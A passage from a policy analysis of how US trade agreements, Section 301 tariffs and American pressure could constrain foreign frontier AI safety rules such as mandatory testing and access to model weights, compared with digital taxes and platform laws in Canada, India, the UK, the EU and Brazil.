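Data transfer is a smaller issue, which would arise if a government required developers to keep safety logs or incident records on local servers. In its agreement, Indonesia promised not to require companies to process data onshore, particularly in finance, provided its authorities have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to data held abroad. A safety regulator could follow this precedent and ask for the same access instead of requiring local storage.

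The agreements also limit a partner's power to retest American goods that already meet US or international standards. CCIA expects these clauses to help AI-enabled hardware and connected devices. The clauses could stop a partner from demanding its own certification of an American robot, but they would be hard to apply to a frontier model that users reach over the internet, because that is a service, not a good.

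### Does a compute threshold discriminate?

Suppose Malaysia copied the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and only American models exceeded it. Malaysia could argue that its promise on digital services covers only open discrimination, because the negotiators included "in fact" in the tax clause but not in the digital services clause. The US could answer that "discriminate" in trade law ordinarily includes discrimination in effect.

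The US itself lost a case on those grounds in 2012, when the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled for Indonesia. Congress had banned flavoured cigarettes except menthol. The law named no country, but most of the clove cigarettes it banned came from Indonesia, while nearly all the menthol cigarettes on the market were American.

A claim like Indonesia's needs a similar product that escapes the rule. In the cigarette case this was menthol. Malaysia has no frontier developer, so no local model would escape the threshold in the same way. However, most of the general services clauses also compare American suppliers with those of third countries, and there the US has a better argument. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion parameters active at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). The usual estimate is six operations per active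 parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the EU threshold. American negotiators could say that such a rule binds American developers and exempts a capable Chinese competitor. The objection would be much weaker once a Chinese or French model exceeded the threshold, and basing the threshold on measured capability would largely avoid the objection.

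A neutral judge would probably accept a compute threshold that a government applied to everyone and could justify on the basis of risk. USTR might not, based on its case against France's digital services tax.

Ecuador would be in a weaker position than Malaysia, because it promised to refrain from "new barriers that restrict U.S. services suppliers", and the promise doesn't depend on how it treats other suppliers. CCIA groups this with the non-discrimination clauses, but read literally, it would also cover a test applied equally to every developer. South Korea's non-binding pledge has a similar problem, since it covers "unnecessary barriers" as well as discrimination. A government can show fairly easily that it treats companies alike, but showing that a particular test is necessary is harder when experts still disagree about which tests work.

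### Testing, source code and model weights

Mandatory testing before release is the duty most open to challenge under the source-code clause, because a developer that refuses the test cannot do business in the country. Whether it breaches the clause depends on what the evaluators need. In most tests for dangerous capabilities, they send the model prompts and grade its answers, which requires an account or a software interface but no code. The clause also refers to "a particular technology", and the US could still object that an unreleased model is one. But the clause is aimed at forced transfers of know-how, and paying customers would get much the same access a few weeks later.

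Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are a harder case. Anyone who has them can run the model with fairly little extra code. Evaluators may want them for deeper tests, such as examining the model's internal workings or retraining it to see what it can do without its safeguards. Weights are surely a developer's technology or "proprietary knowledge", so the prohibition covers them even though they are not source code in the ordinary sense, since nobody writes them.

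The exception for regulators is narrower than the prohibition. It covers only "the source code of software, or an algorithm expressed in that source code". Read literally, this wording would let a regulator investigating a serious accident obtain the code that runs a model but not the weights that determine its behaviour. The negotiators may not have intended this strange result. A partner could reply that it doesn't need the exception, because a demand made during an investigation is not a condition for doing business. That argument is fairly strong after the model's release, but weak if the government wants the weights before it allows the model onto the market.

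The exception has two other limits:

- The investigation or inspection must be "specific". A standing order to hand over the code of every new model would be hard to defend, though a regulator could open a separate examination of each model.
- The code must go to a regulator or court. A law that forced developers to show their code to private auditors would not clearly qualify, nor would one that gave access to a government research institute without regulatory powers. Bangladesh and Malaysia have some extra room, because their agreements leave commercially negotiated contracts alone. A developer that chose its own auditor and agreed terms with it could rely on this.

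At least five partners (Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia) exempted government purchasing from the source-code clause, so their governments can ask for deeper access to a model when they are the customer than when they are only the regulator.

### The older clause in the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement

The ARTs' exception for regulators and courts comes almost unchanged from Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020. That article bars the three governments from demanding access to the source code of software owned by a person from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software.

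The prohibition is narrower, however, and does not cover "technology" or "proprietary knowledge", so weights probably fall outside it. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". One could describe a trained model that way, but its weights are learned numbers stored in a file, not "expressed in" source code. American negotiators widened the prohibition for the ARTs but seem to have kept the old exception, which would explain the gap over weights.

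Article 19.16 protects American, Canadian and Mexican software owners, while the ART clauses protect only American ones. Canada or Mexico could also defend an AI law before a dispute panel and invoke an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health.

Critics have long worried that such clauses would obstruct AI audits. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, warned in *Algorithms Off-limits?* (2022) that accountability would suffer. One concern is that regulators often need to check a system before they suspect anything specific. Another is that academics and journalists, rather than regulators, do much of the best auditing. In October 2023, the Biden administration took the general concern seriously enough to withdraw US support for similar source-code rules in World Trade Organization talks, saying that governments needed room to debate their own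 digital policies.

Defenders of the clause have a good case that its exception allows official inspections. The words "inspection" and "examination" ordinarily describe supervision and do not imply wrongdoing. Even CCIA, whose members would gain from a stricter reading, accepts that under the ARTs regulators and courts can still require companies to provide code. The EU's experience also supports this reading. It accepted a source-code clause in its 2020 trade agreement with the UK and later passed the AI Act, which lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

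The critics are more persuasive about private auditors and routine checks. Article 19.16 leaves room for a public authority to audit one model at a time, but less room for many outsiders to inspect any model's code. Frontier AI safety rules mostly rely on case-by-case audits by public authorities, so the article is unlikely to block them.

### Enforcement without a tribunal

The enforcement articles of the ARTs do not provide for a tribunal. If the US considers that a partner has broken a promise, it must seek consultations "when practicable" and can then act under its own law. Most partners formally have the same right, but a Cambodian tariff on American goods, for example, would do little damage to the US. In practice, the US decides whether there has been a breach and how to respond.

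Bangladesh explicitly agreed that if consultations fail, the US may restore the "reciprocal" tariff rate that Trump announced for Bangladesh in April 2025. Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the US would need another legal basis for that rate, most naturally Section 301. Under Section 301, USTR must normally respond when a country violates a trade agreement, but it can choose whether to respond to practices that are merely "unreasonable". An ART in force could therefore make a tariff more likely as well as easier to justify.

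Keeping every promise does not guarantee lower tariffs. In all the agreements except Cambodia's, the partners accepted that the US may impose tariffs over unfair practices, import surges or economic and national security. Malaysian goods already face the forced-labour tariff, and USTR has proposed adding the overcapacity tariff. Malaysia's commitments under the ART will partly determine whether its goods face the higher rate of 25%, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*. Johari replied that all the tariffs together must not exceed 19%.

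Malaysia's agreement is not in force, yet USTR proposes to hold the country to it. If Malaysia now drafted an AI testing law, it could have an excellent legal argument about weights and algorithms and still face the higher tariff. The wording still matters informally, because USTR can cite it when accusing Malaysia of a breach and the Malaysian government can cite it in response. It also matters inside the partner's government. The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025) reported that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told Parliament in November 2025 that the deal was non-binding and that Malaysia kept full autonomy. A trade ministry trying to keep tariffs below 19% has good reason to read the agreement more cautiously, and it may object to a draft AI law long before US officials see it.

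## Whether Washington treats AI safety rules like platform and tax rules

The clauses and tariff laws described above matter for frontier AI only if American officials use them against AI rules. Officials have criticised foreign AI regulation since the start of Trump's second term, but have acted against it much less than against digital taxes and platform laws. The table sorts US actions from mildest to most severe.

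| US action | Digital services taxes | Platform rules | AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism in speeches | Frequent | Frequent | Vice President Vance in Paris, February 2025 |
| Listing as a trade barrier | Eight jurisdictions in 2026 | Nine jurisdictions in 2026, for digital competition laws alone | The EU AI Act, in 2025 and 2026 |
| Request in negotiations | A clause in all ten ARTs; talks with Canada | Non-discrimination clauses; talks with the EU about the DMA | A letter against the EU's Code of Practice, April 2025 |
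| Formal investigation | France in 2019, ten more jurisdictions in 2020 | Brazil in 2025, as part of a wider case | None known |
| Penalty | Tariffs on French goods, suspended before they took effect | Visa bans on five Europeans, December 2025 | None known |

A dispute can skip a stage. The State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the United States over the DSA without any trade investigation of that law. Threats are also hard to classify. Trump's August 2025 warning covered all digital regulations, which would include AI rules if read literally, but he did not name any AI law.

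As of early December 2026, Washington seems to have gone no further than requests in opposing AI safety rules. The investigations that USTR is now preparing may not change this. SBS, citing Politico, reports that the EU case would cover the DMA and other rules that Washington thinks disadvantage big American technology firms, but does not mention an AI law. The July request from Congress was also about platform law, and *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that 25 members signed it.

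### What the trade barrier reports object to

Each year USTR sends the president and Congress the National Trade Estimate, a report on foreign trade barriers. USTR prepares it with other agencies and embassies and asks the public for comments (USTR 2026), so companies have an easy way to get a foreign law listed. A listing has no legal effect by itself, but it can still matter. Trump held up a copy of the 2025 edition when he announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, and Greer introduced the 2026 edition by saying that the ARTs were removing the kind of barriers it describes.

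The Biden administration dropped the AI Act, then still a proposal, from the list in 2024, along with the DMA and the DSA. TACD (2024), a forum of American and European consumer organisations, welcomed this as recognition that countries may legislate for public purposes. The Act returned to the list in 2025. NetChoice, a trade association of large internet companies, praises the change in *Trump's USTR Puts America First* (2025) and summarises the new entry as "a new compliance burden". It does not say whether USTR objected to the duties on frontier models or to the much larger body of rules for high-risk systems.

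The 2026 edition covers more countries. The figures below come from *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (2026), in which Melinda St. Louis, who directs trade work at the consumer group Public Citizen, counted the edition's digital entries.

| Subject | Jurisdictions listed in 2025 | Jurisdictions listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on moving data across borders | 27 | 34 |
| Digital competition laws | 6, including revenue-sharing | 9 |
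| Revenue-sharing with local media | Counted above | 6 |
| Digital services taxes or equivalents | 8 | 8 |
| AI policies | 1 (the EU) | 6 |

Most of the rise from one jurisdiction to six probably reflects complaints about attempts to build local AI industries, rather than a campaign against AI regulation. Even St. Louis, a strong critic of the report, describes the five additions as "largely" complaints of this kind. USTR objects to Japan's subsidies for domestic AI and to procurement rules in South Korea and Ecuador. St. Louis does not name the other two jurisdictions.

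The Korean entry includes an example of such a complaint. In May 2025, South Korea's science ministry accepted bids for high-performance graphics processors and cloud services only from Korean companies, and American cloud firms told USTR that the ministry had shut them out. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) reports that the entry has a new section on this, alongside complaints about cloud security certification and Korean encryption standards. South Korea's general AI law took effect in January 2026, but neither this account nor St. Louis's mentions an American objection to it.

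A government can run a test for dangerous capabilities without buying only local chips, so if USTR objects mainly to the chip preference, the government could drop it and keep the test. The EU AI Act is the only listed AI policy that clearly contains safety duties, and it also covers much else. Public Citizen's material is not entirely consistent on this point. Its *Map* (2026), which counts targeted digital policies in 76 countries, lists AI "safeguards imposing transparency and accountability measures" among them, but that phrase may just describe the AI Act.

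Industry groups do not give AI the same priority either. When CCIA (2026) welcomed the 2026 edition, it highlighted digital taxes, platform regulation, data localisation, cloud restrictions, local content quotas and payments for news, but did not mention AI rules. The only complaint about AI in the Townhall column urging Trump to open the EU investigation is about the billions of euros in public money for European AI infrastructure and cloud contracts.

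### A speech, a plan and a letter

JD Vance gave the administration's best-known statement on foreign AI regulation at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did the United Kingdom.

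In the speech, Vance was hostile to AI safety as a subject, but his specific complaints were about platform and privacy rules. He criticised the DSA for making platforms police misinformation, and the EU's data protection law for its compliance costs. He did not ask any government to repeal a rule on testing frontier models. Few such rules existed, since the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models would not take effect for another six months.

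*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says relatively little about foreign AI laws and proposes no tariffs over them. Its main passage on the subject criticises international bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7, saying that too many of their efforts have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have come under Chinese influence. It directs American diplomats to argue for approaches that favour innovation. The plan also calls for the US government to be at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and assigns much of this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute.

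The most direct American objection to an AI safety rule came between the speech and the plan. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the European Commission and several governments to oppose the draft Code of Practice for GPAI models. Developers can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies to models with systemic risk. The objection was to a frontier AI rule in particular, so it belongs in the third row of the table.

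The request failed. The Commission published the final Code in July 2025 with the safety chapter still in it, and the US does not appear to have punished the EU for keeping it. Washington reached a tariff deal with Brussels the same month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said that the AI Act, like the DSA and the DMA, was "not part of trade negotiations from our side", according to the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*. She could speak only for the European side, and Lutnick later brought digital rules into the steel talks.

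American criticism can have an effect even without a penalty. *Trump II and Digital Governance* (Velliet 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, argues that the US strategy against digital regulation also relies on European actors, including businesses and far-right lawmakers. When Vance attacks a rule, its opponents in Europe can quote him. If the rule is later softened, it is hard to tell how much American criticism contributed, because many European companies wanted lighter AI rules for their own reasons.

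### The Technology Prosperity Deals

The United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals with the UK in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. These are non-binding memorandums on cooperation in AI, quantum computing and other technologies, and are separate from the trade agreements. In each, the governments say they will promote "pro-innovation" AI policy frameworks. The Korean deal also mentions reducing operational burdens for technology companies.

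The deals do not define "pro-innovation", so American officials could quote it against a partner that proposed mandatory testing, and the partner could quote it in defence. Virkkunen, who has not signed such a deal, has argued that pro-innovation regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The deals also continue cooperation between CAISI and the partners' AI safety institutes on measuring what advanced models can do, so it would be odd to read them as a promise not to test models.

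In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the US had suspended the British deal because of slow progress on British trade barriers, such as food standards. The dispute was not about AI rules, and the UK had no frontier AI law for Washington to object to. Washington withheld cooperation on AI to get concessions on trade.

### The argument that AI rules will get the same treatment

If Washington objects to European fines on Google for its search results, why would it accept a fine on Google for its AI model? Nagrath, writing for ITIF in September 2026, sets out the complaint in much the same terms that American officials use about platform law:

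- American chatbots receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones 0.03%, so American firms carry most of the cost of compliance.
- The Act calculates the maximum fine from a company's worldwide revenue, including revenue from businesses that have nothing to do with AI.
- Chinese developers, which sell little in Europe, can spend the money they save on catching up with the United States.

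The point about fines is a serious one, though Nagrath overstates it for frontier developers. The 7% ceiling she cites is for the Act's most serious violations, such as running a banned system. For GPAI models the ceiling is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Nagrath gives Microsoft's revenue for 2025 as $281.7 billion, about $13 billion of it from AI. A 3% fine on Microsoft could therefore reach:

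0.03 × $281.7 billion ≈ $8.5 billion

This is about two thirds of the AI revenue. The Commission would probably not impose the maximum for a late document, but an American official could quote the figure to great effect.

The claim of discrimination against American firms is weaker for the EU's AI rules than for the DMA. American firms run nearly all the services that the DMA covers. Nagrath cites an estimate that 12 developers have probably trained a model above the EU's compute threshold, of which seven are American, one is European and four are from elsewhere. The threshold has evidently begun to cover some of America's competitors, although they have far fewer European users.

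Unlike ITIF's earlier paper on the DMA, Nagrath's does not propose a trade investigation of the AI Act, even as a last resort. She wants Europe to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington. Another critic, the law and economics centre ICLE, asked USTR to list the AI Act as a trade barrier but advised against retaliatory tariffs. So even the Act's critics have mostly not asked for the strongest response to it.

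### Reasons for Washington to hold back

AI safety rules cost American companies less than digital taxes do. A digital tax takes a share of a company's revenue every year regardless of its conduct, while a developer that complies with a safety rule pays only for staff and testing. ICLE estimates that the AI Act, like several other EU laws, directly costs major American technology firms more than $100 million a year. If Microsoft alone paid $100 million, that would be less than 0.04% of its revenue. The $100 million estimate is a minimum and excludes delayed launches, which probably worry developers more than the direct costs.

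Developers also disagree with each other about the rules, which makes it harder for Washington to act on behalf of the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, though Google warned that requirements slowing approvals or exposing trade secrets could hold back European AI. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts, especially those on copyright, would harm innovation.

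Elon Musk's xAI thus accepted the safety chapter, which covers severe risks, and rejected the rest. This is limited evidence of support for the safety rules, because the Act binds these developers whether or not they sign, and signing makes it easier to show compliance. Still, none of them has treated the safety chapter as a reason to leave the European market. Companies' objections to platform law go further, and in 2025 Apple asked the Commission to repeal the DMA.

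Trade associations are less divided than the developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Congress it had "significant concerns" about the AI Act, and the Consumer Technology Association included AI measures among the trade barriers it wanted USTR to address. Their members include many companies that use AI without training frontier models, and the rules for high-risk systems would affect these companies more. USTR hears from such groups every year, so it could make a case against the AI Act even if the largest developers did not want one.

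The US government also has its own security concerns about frontier models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to a limited group of organisations. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the White House then considered making tests compulsory before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. On 5 May CAISI announced evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

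If the US made testing before release compulsory at home, its negotiators could hardly call the same requirement unfair abroad. When USTR decides whether a foreign practice is unreasonable, Section 301 requires it to consider, where appropriate, the opportunities foreign firms have in the United States. But developers' agreements with CAISI are voluntary, so for now Washington can still object that a foreign government is forcing developers to do something they do voluntarily in the United States.

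Security worries could also make American officials less willing to give foreigners access to the models. Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată* reports that in June 2026 the administration told Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for foreign citizens, including those of allied countries. Officials who think a model is too dangerous for customers in an allied country may also object to giving that country's inspectors its weights. Requirements to report incidents or publish frameworks would raise this concern less.

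### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. American states cannot discriminate against American developers as he accuses Europe of doing, so the order suggests that the administration objects to AI regulation itself, not only to foreign regulation. The order's stated reasons, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), are that state laws differ from each other, which makes compliance difficult for start-ups, and that they "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". The Justice Department makes a similar complaint about the EU in the case over X's fine.

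The order singles out Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination by algorithms, and claims that such laws force models to give false results. It doesn't criticize tests for biological or cyber risks. But it tells the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Officials could argue that the publication and reporting duties in California's SB 53 do this.

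The administration has been slow to carry out the order. It planned to sue states and to use federal agencies against their laws, but three steps due on 11 March 2026, including guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, were still not complete or public on 24 April, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Congress has not helped much either. Jordamøn recalls that the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

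The order should worry foreign governments more as a sign of the administration's attitude than as a sign of what it will do. Trump directly controls visas and, through USTR, has considerable control over tariffs. He cannot use tariffs against Colorado, so his difficulties there are weak evidence of how he would treat the EU. As long as California's law stands, though, other countries can ask why a developer that reports incidents to California should not also report them to, for example, South Korea.

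### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chipmaker Nvidia and all five of the usual American frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

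This makes the Paris speech a poor guide to American policy in late 2026. The administration declined to talk about safety then, but it now wants outside auditors for frontier developers, which is close to what some foreign laws require. American officials may therefore find it harder to claim that outside scrutiny is unreasonable in itself. They could also cite the accord against foreign rules, arguing that developers already answer to auditors at home and that a second set of checks by the EU only adds cost. A foreign regulator could reasonably reply that it has no say in choosing the auditors and cannot penalize a company that ignores them.

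Trump has not accepted the reasoning behind AI safety rules either. He has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to Uuk, and Washington still opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. The administration seems much more comfortable with oversight that it arranges itself and companies accept voluntarily than with the same oversight made compulsory by another government.

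### The reaction to EU enforcement so far

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI, and a month later it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Washington does not appear to have responded with a tariff threat or an investigation. In early October Virkkunen said the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American resistance.

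By contrast, Trump attacked the €890 million Google fine in July the day after it was issued. He may care less about AI rules, or a letter asking for documents may provoke him less than a large fine. The second explanation is hard to dismiss while the Commission has not fined anyone over a GPAI model.

The history of digital taxes gives some reason for optimism, however. USTR opened its case against France's tax in July 2019, a day before the French parliament finished passing it. American officials can therefore act against a foreign rule before it costs companies anything, if they care enough. By December 2026, USTR had not opened such a case against the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which had applied for 16 months.

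A developer's reaction to a first fine would matter a great deal. If the Commission fined OpenAI for failing to report a serious incident, American security officials might privately agree with the fine, and rival developers might be glad. A fine on Google or Meta over training data or copyright would look much more like the disputes Trump already pursues. AI safety rules could also become a target without any fine. The notice that opens a Section 301 case defines which practices USTR will investigate, and if it describes the EU's "digital regulations" broadly enough, lobbyists can ask USTR to include the AI Act.

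## Where tax and platform rules gave way, and where they held

Washington has hardly used tariffs against AI safety rules, so the best evidence of what its pressure can do comes from digital taxes and platform laws. Three governments dropped or suspended a digital tax in 2025. Others kept their rules, delayed them, or continued legislating despite a tariff.

### A count of digital policies before and after the memorandum

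Giardini (2025) tried to measure the effect of US pressure in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, written for Global Trade Alert, a Swiss-based monitor of trade policy. He compared the eight months before Trump's memorandum of 21 February 2025 with the eight months after it, using the Digital Policy Alert database, which records government action on digital rules, from draft laws to enforcement.

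The total fell only 4%, from 2,428 entries to 2,328, but direct-tax developments fell by more than half and restrictions on data flows by about a quarter. Among the data restrictions, binding rules and enforcement fell more than non-binding guidance.

Giardini concludes that a chilling effect is emerging, though he says that he does not infer causality. That caution is justified, for several reasons:

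- Late entries: The second period ended about six weeks before he published, so the database probably lacked some recent events. This could explain a 4% fall in the total, but it would explain a halving of tax entries only if those arrive unusually late.
- Season: The first period ran from late June to late February and included most countries' autumn budgets and the new year, when many tax changes begin. The second period missed most of that season. For taxes, this is probably the larger problem.
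- No control group: Trump threatened nearly everyone, so Giardini could not compare exposed governments with unexposed ones. The nearest substitute is the rest of digital policy, which fell much less than taxes did.
- A blurred starting date: The memorandum imposed no penalties itself and only called for studies and recommendations, as Allen, Leiter and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes*, explain. Some governments may have started holding back when Trump won the election in November 2024. If so, the comparison understates the effect.

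Giardini also does not give the absolute number of tax entries. If it was small, a few countries could account for much of the fall. The individual cases are therefore more informative than the totals.

### Canada, India and Pakistan

Canada rescinded its 3% DST on 29 June 2025, the day before companies owed their first payments. This brought Trump back to the talks, but on 1 August he raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the USMCA from 25% to 35%. In October he broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement.

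India removed its 6% levy on digital advertising in April 2025. It had dropped a 2% levy on online commerce in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so American pressure may only have sped up a change India was already making. India got little in return, and by the end of August most of its exports to the United States faced a 50% tariff, half of which Washington had imposed over India's purchases of Russian oil.

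Pakistan suspended its 5% tax on foreign digital sellers in July 2025, the month it took effect. At the end of July, Trump cut his planned tariff on Pakistan from 29% to 19%. The two sides were negotiating over much else, so suspending the tax was at most part of what Pakistan gave in return for the lower tariff.

Giardini also lists partial retreats. The French government resisted a parliamentary vote to raise its DST, and Switzerland delayed publishing a draft platform law because of its tariff negotiations. Malaysia conceded less. It kept its 6% service tax on digital services, which raised about $387 million in 2024, despite its promise to Washington on discriminatory digital taxes. The trade ministry says Malaysia never agreed to abolish the tax, only to apply it fairly.

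### The British tax

The UK has charged a 2% DST since 2020, and its May 2025 trade deal with the United States left the tax in place. In April 2026 Trump threatened a "big tariff" unless the UK dropped it, according to *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), an article for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. In June he threatened a 100% tariff on any country with a DST, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026), so the threat applied to the UK too.

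In August the US administration warned that its tariff threat was "not a bluff", and the British government signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). In a letter dated 21 September, civil society groups asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the chancellor to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026).

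The Budget of 28 October was an obvious occasion to abolish the tax. *UK Autumn Budget 2026* (Amdor, Brown and colleagues, 2026) lists no change to it among the headline measures, so it has apparently survived, though the government may still be willing to trade it away. Extending it to AI companies would bring OpenAI and Anthropic into a dispute that has mostly concerned Amazon, Google and Meta.

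### The EU and South Korea

The European Commission reportedly delayed several fines in 2025 because of trade tensions, but it did impose them. Giardini lists €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta under the DMA, and €2.95 billion for Google over advertising technology. The €890 million fine on Google followed in July 2026. Pressure seems to have affected the timing more than the outcome. It may also have made the fines smaller, but outsiders would find that hard to detect.

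Costa's proposal for an EU-wide DST is less secure. Every member state must agree to a new EU tax, so one refusal would block it, and TechCentral.ie reports that Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. If the proposal fails, American pressure may not be the reason. The Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, opposes the tax because he says it would hurt Europe's competitiveness, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several companies that would pay it.

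In November 2025, South Korea made a pledge on digital rules that specifically mentions platform regulation. It had not passed its long-debated platform competition bill at the time, and Giardini reports that USTR had signalled an investigation if Seoul went ahead with such rules. The pledge may have delayed action, but a year later USTR was preparing a digital investigation of South Korea anyway.

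### Brazil paid a tariff and kept legislating

USTR opened a Section 301 investigation of Brazil on 15 July 2025, covering digital trade, electronic payments, corruption, deforestation and several other subjects. Mondaq's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices In Six Issue Areas Actionable* sets out the June 2026 findings. The two main digital complaints were that Brazilian courts had secretly ordered American social networks to remove political content and suspend users, and that the central bank both regulates and owns Pix, the national instant-payment system, which competes with American card companies. USTR made no finding for now on a June 2025 decision by Brazil's Supreme Court that made platforms more liable for what users post.

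The investigation ended in a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods from 22 July 2026. Beef, coffee, orange juice, aircraft, some energy products and goods already subject to Section 232 tariffs were exempt, according to National Law Review's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026). When USTR announced the tariff, Greer accused Brazil of "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech". He also complained about illegal logging and corruption, so it is unclear how much of the 25% was for digital policy.

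Brazil held out, taking steps under its Economic Reciprocity Law, which allows countermeasures, and bringing a case at the World Trade Organization. On 25 November USTR proposed a 10% duty on finished aircraft, which had been exempt, and higher duties on sugar. Exame's *O que os EUA querem do Brasil?* (2026) reports that USTR cited Brazil's legal preparations and the WTO case among its reasons. Brazil's preparations to retaliate may therefore have made Washington more aggressive. The new duties cannot begin before a hearing on 14 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US proposes surprise new tariffs on Brazil imports*.

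The Brazilian government linked the timing to its digital markets bill, which was about to reach a vote. The Rio Times' *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (2026), written by the site's automated newsroom, notes that USTR's release did not mention technology companies. Greer's stated reason was that Brazil had made "no meaningful progress" since talks began, and both governments agree that Brazil had not conceded.

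Eight days later the lower house passed the bill by 311 votes to 160. It would let Brazil's competition authority, Cade, designate large platforms and impose duties like the DMA's on them.

The bill's rapporteur, Aliel Machado, had narrowed it to win votes. A company must now meet six qualitative criteria instead of four, according to O Liberal's *Câmara rejeita destaques e conclui votação de PL dos mercados digitais*, and Cade may not use its new powers to regulate content moderation. Diario de Pernambuco's *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (2026) reports that the national federations of banks and industry backed the bill after the changes. The sources attribute the changes to domestic resistance, not US pressure, though leaving out content moderation also removes an objection the US often raises.

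Deputies rejected two amendments that would have weakened the bill further, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. One would have required a final conviction before designation, and the other would have given Congress the last word. Brazil has resisted pressure to drop the bill, which still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law.

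### What separates the two groups

The export shares below are approximate and describe goods in 2024, before most of the new tariffs.

| Government | Rule | Exports that go to the US | In force before the pressure? | Main beneficiary at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3% DST | Three quarters | Yes, but no payments yet | Treasury | Rescinded, June 2025 |
| India | 6% levy on online advertising | Just under a fifth | Yes, since 2016 | Treasury | Removed, April 2025 |
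| Pakistan | 5% tax on foreign digital sellers | Just under a fifth | No | Treasury | Suspended, July 2025 |
| UK | 2% DST | About a sixth | Yes, since 2020 | Treasury | Apparently kept, October 2026 |
| EU | DMA | About a fifth, excluding trade inside the EU | Yes | Rival firms and users | Fines delayed, then imposed |
| Brazil | Digital markets bill | About an eighth | No | Local firms and consumers | Passed the lower house, December 2026 |
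| South Korea | Platform competition bill | Just under a fifth | No | Small merchants | Not passed by the November 2025 pledge |

Dependence on American buyers explains much of Canada's decision, but not India's or Pakistan's, since the EU depends on the US about as much as they do and did not give way. India dropped its levy even though it was already in force, and Canada gave up its tax even though it could impose tariffs on American goods and did so in other disputes.

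Who benefits from each measure fits the outcomes better. All three clear retreats were on taxes, and a finance ministry can replace the revenue from a small tax with another one. The DMA and the Brazilian bill promise something to local businesses, which can lobby for them. The British tax is the exception, and campaigners' support for it may have made abolition more awkward. Public opinion probably helped in Brazil too, where American tariffs featured heavily in the October presidential election. However, seven cases are far too few to separate these factors, and governments that quietly abandoned a draft would not appear in the table.

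### A simple calculation

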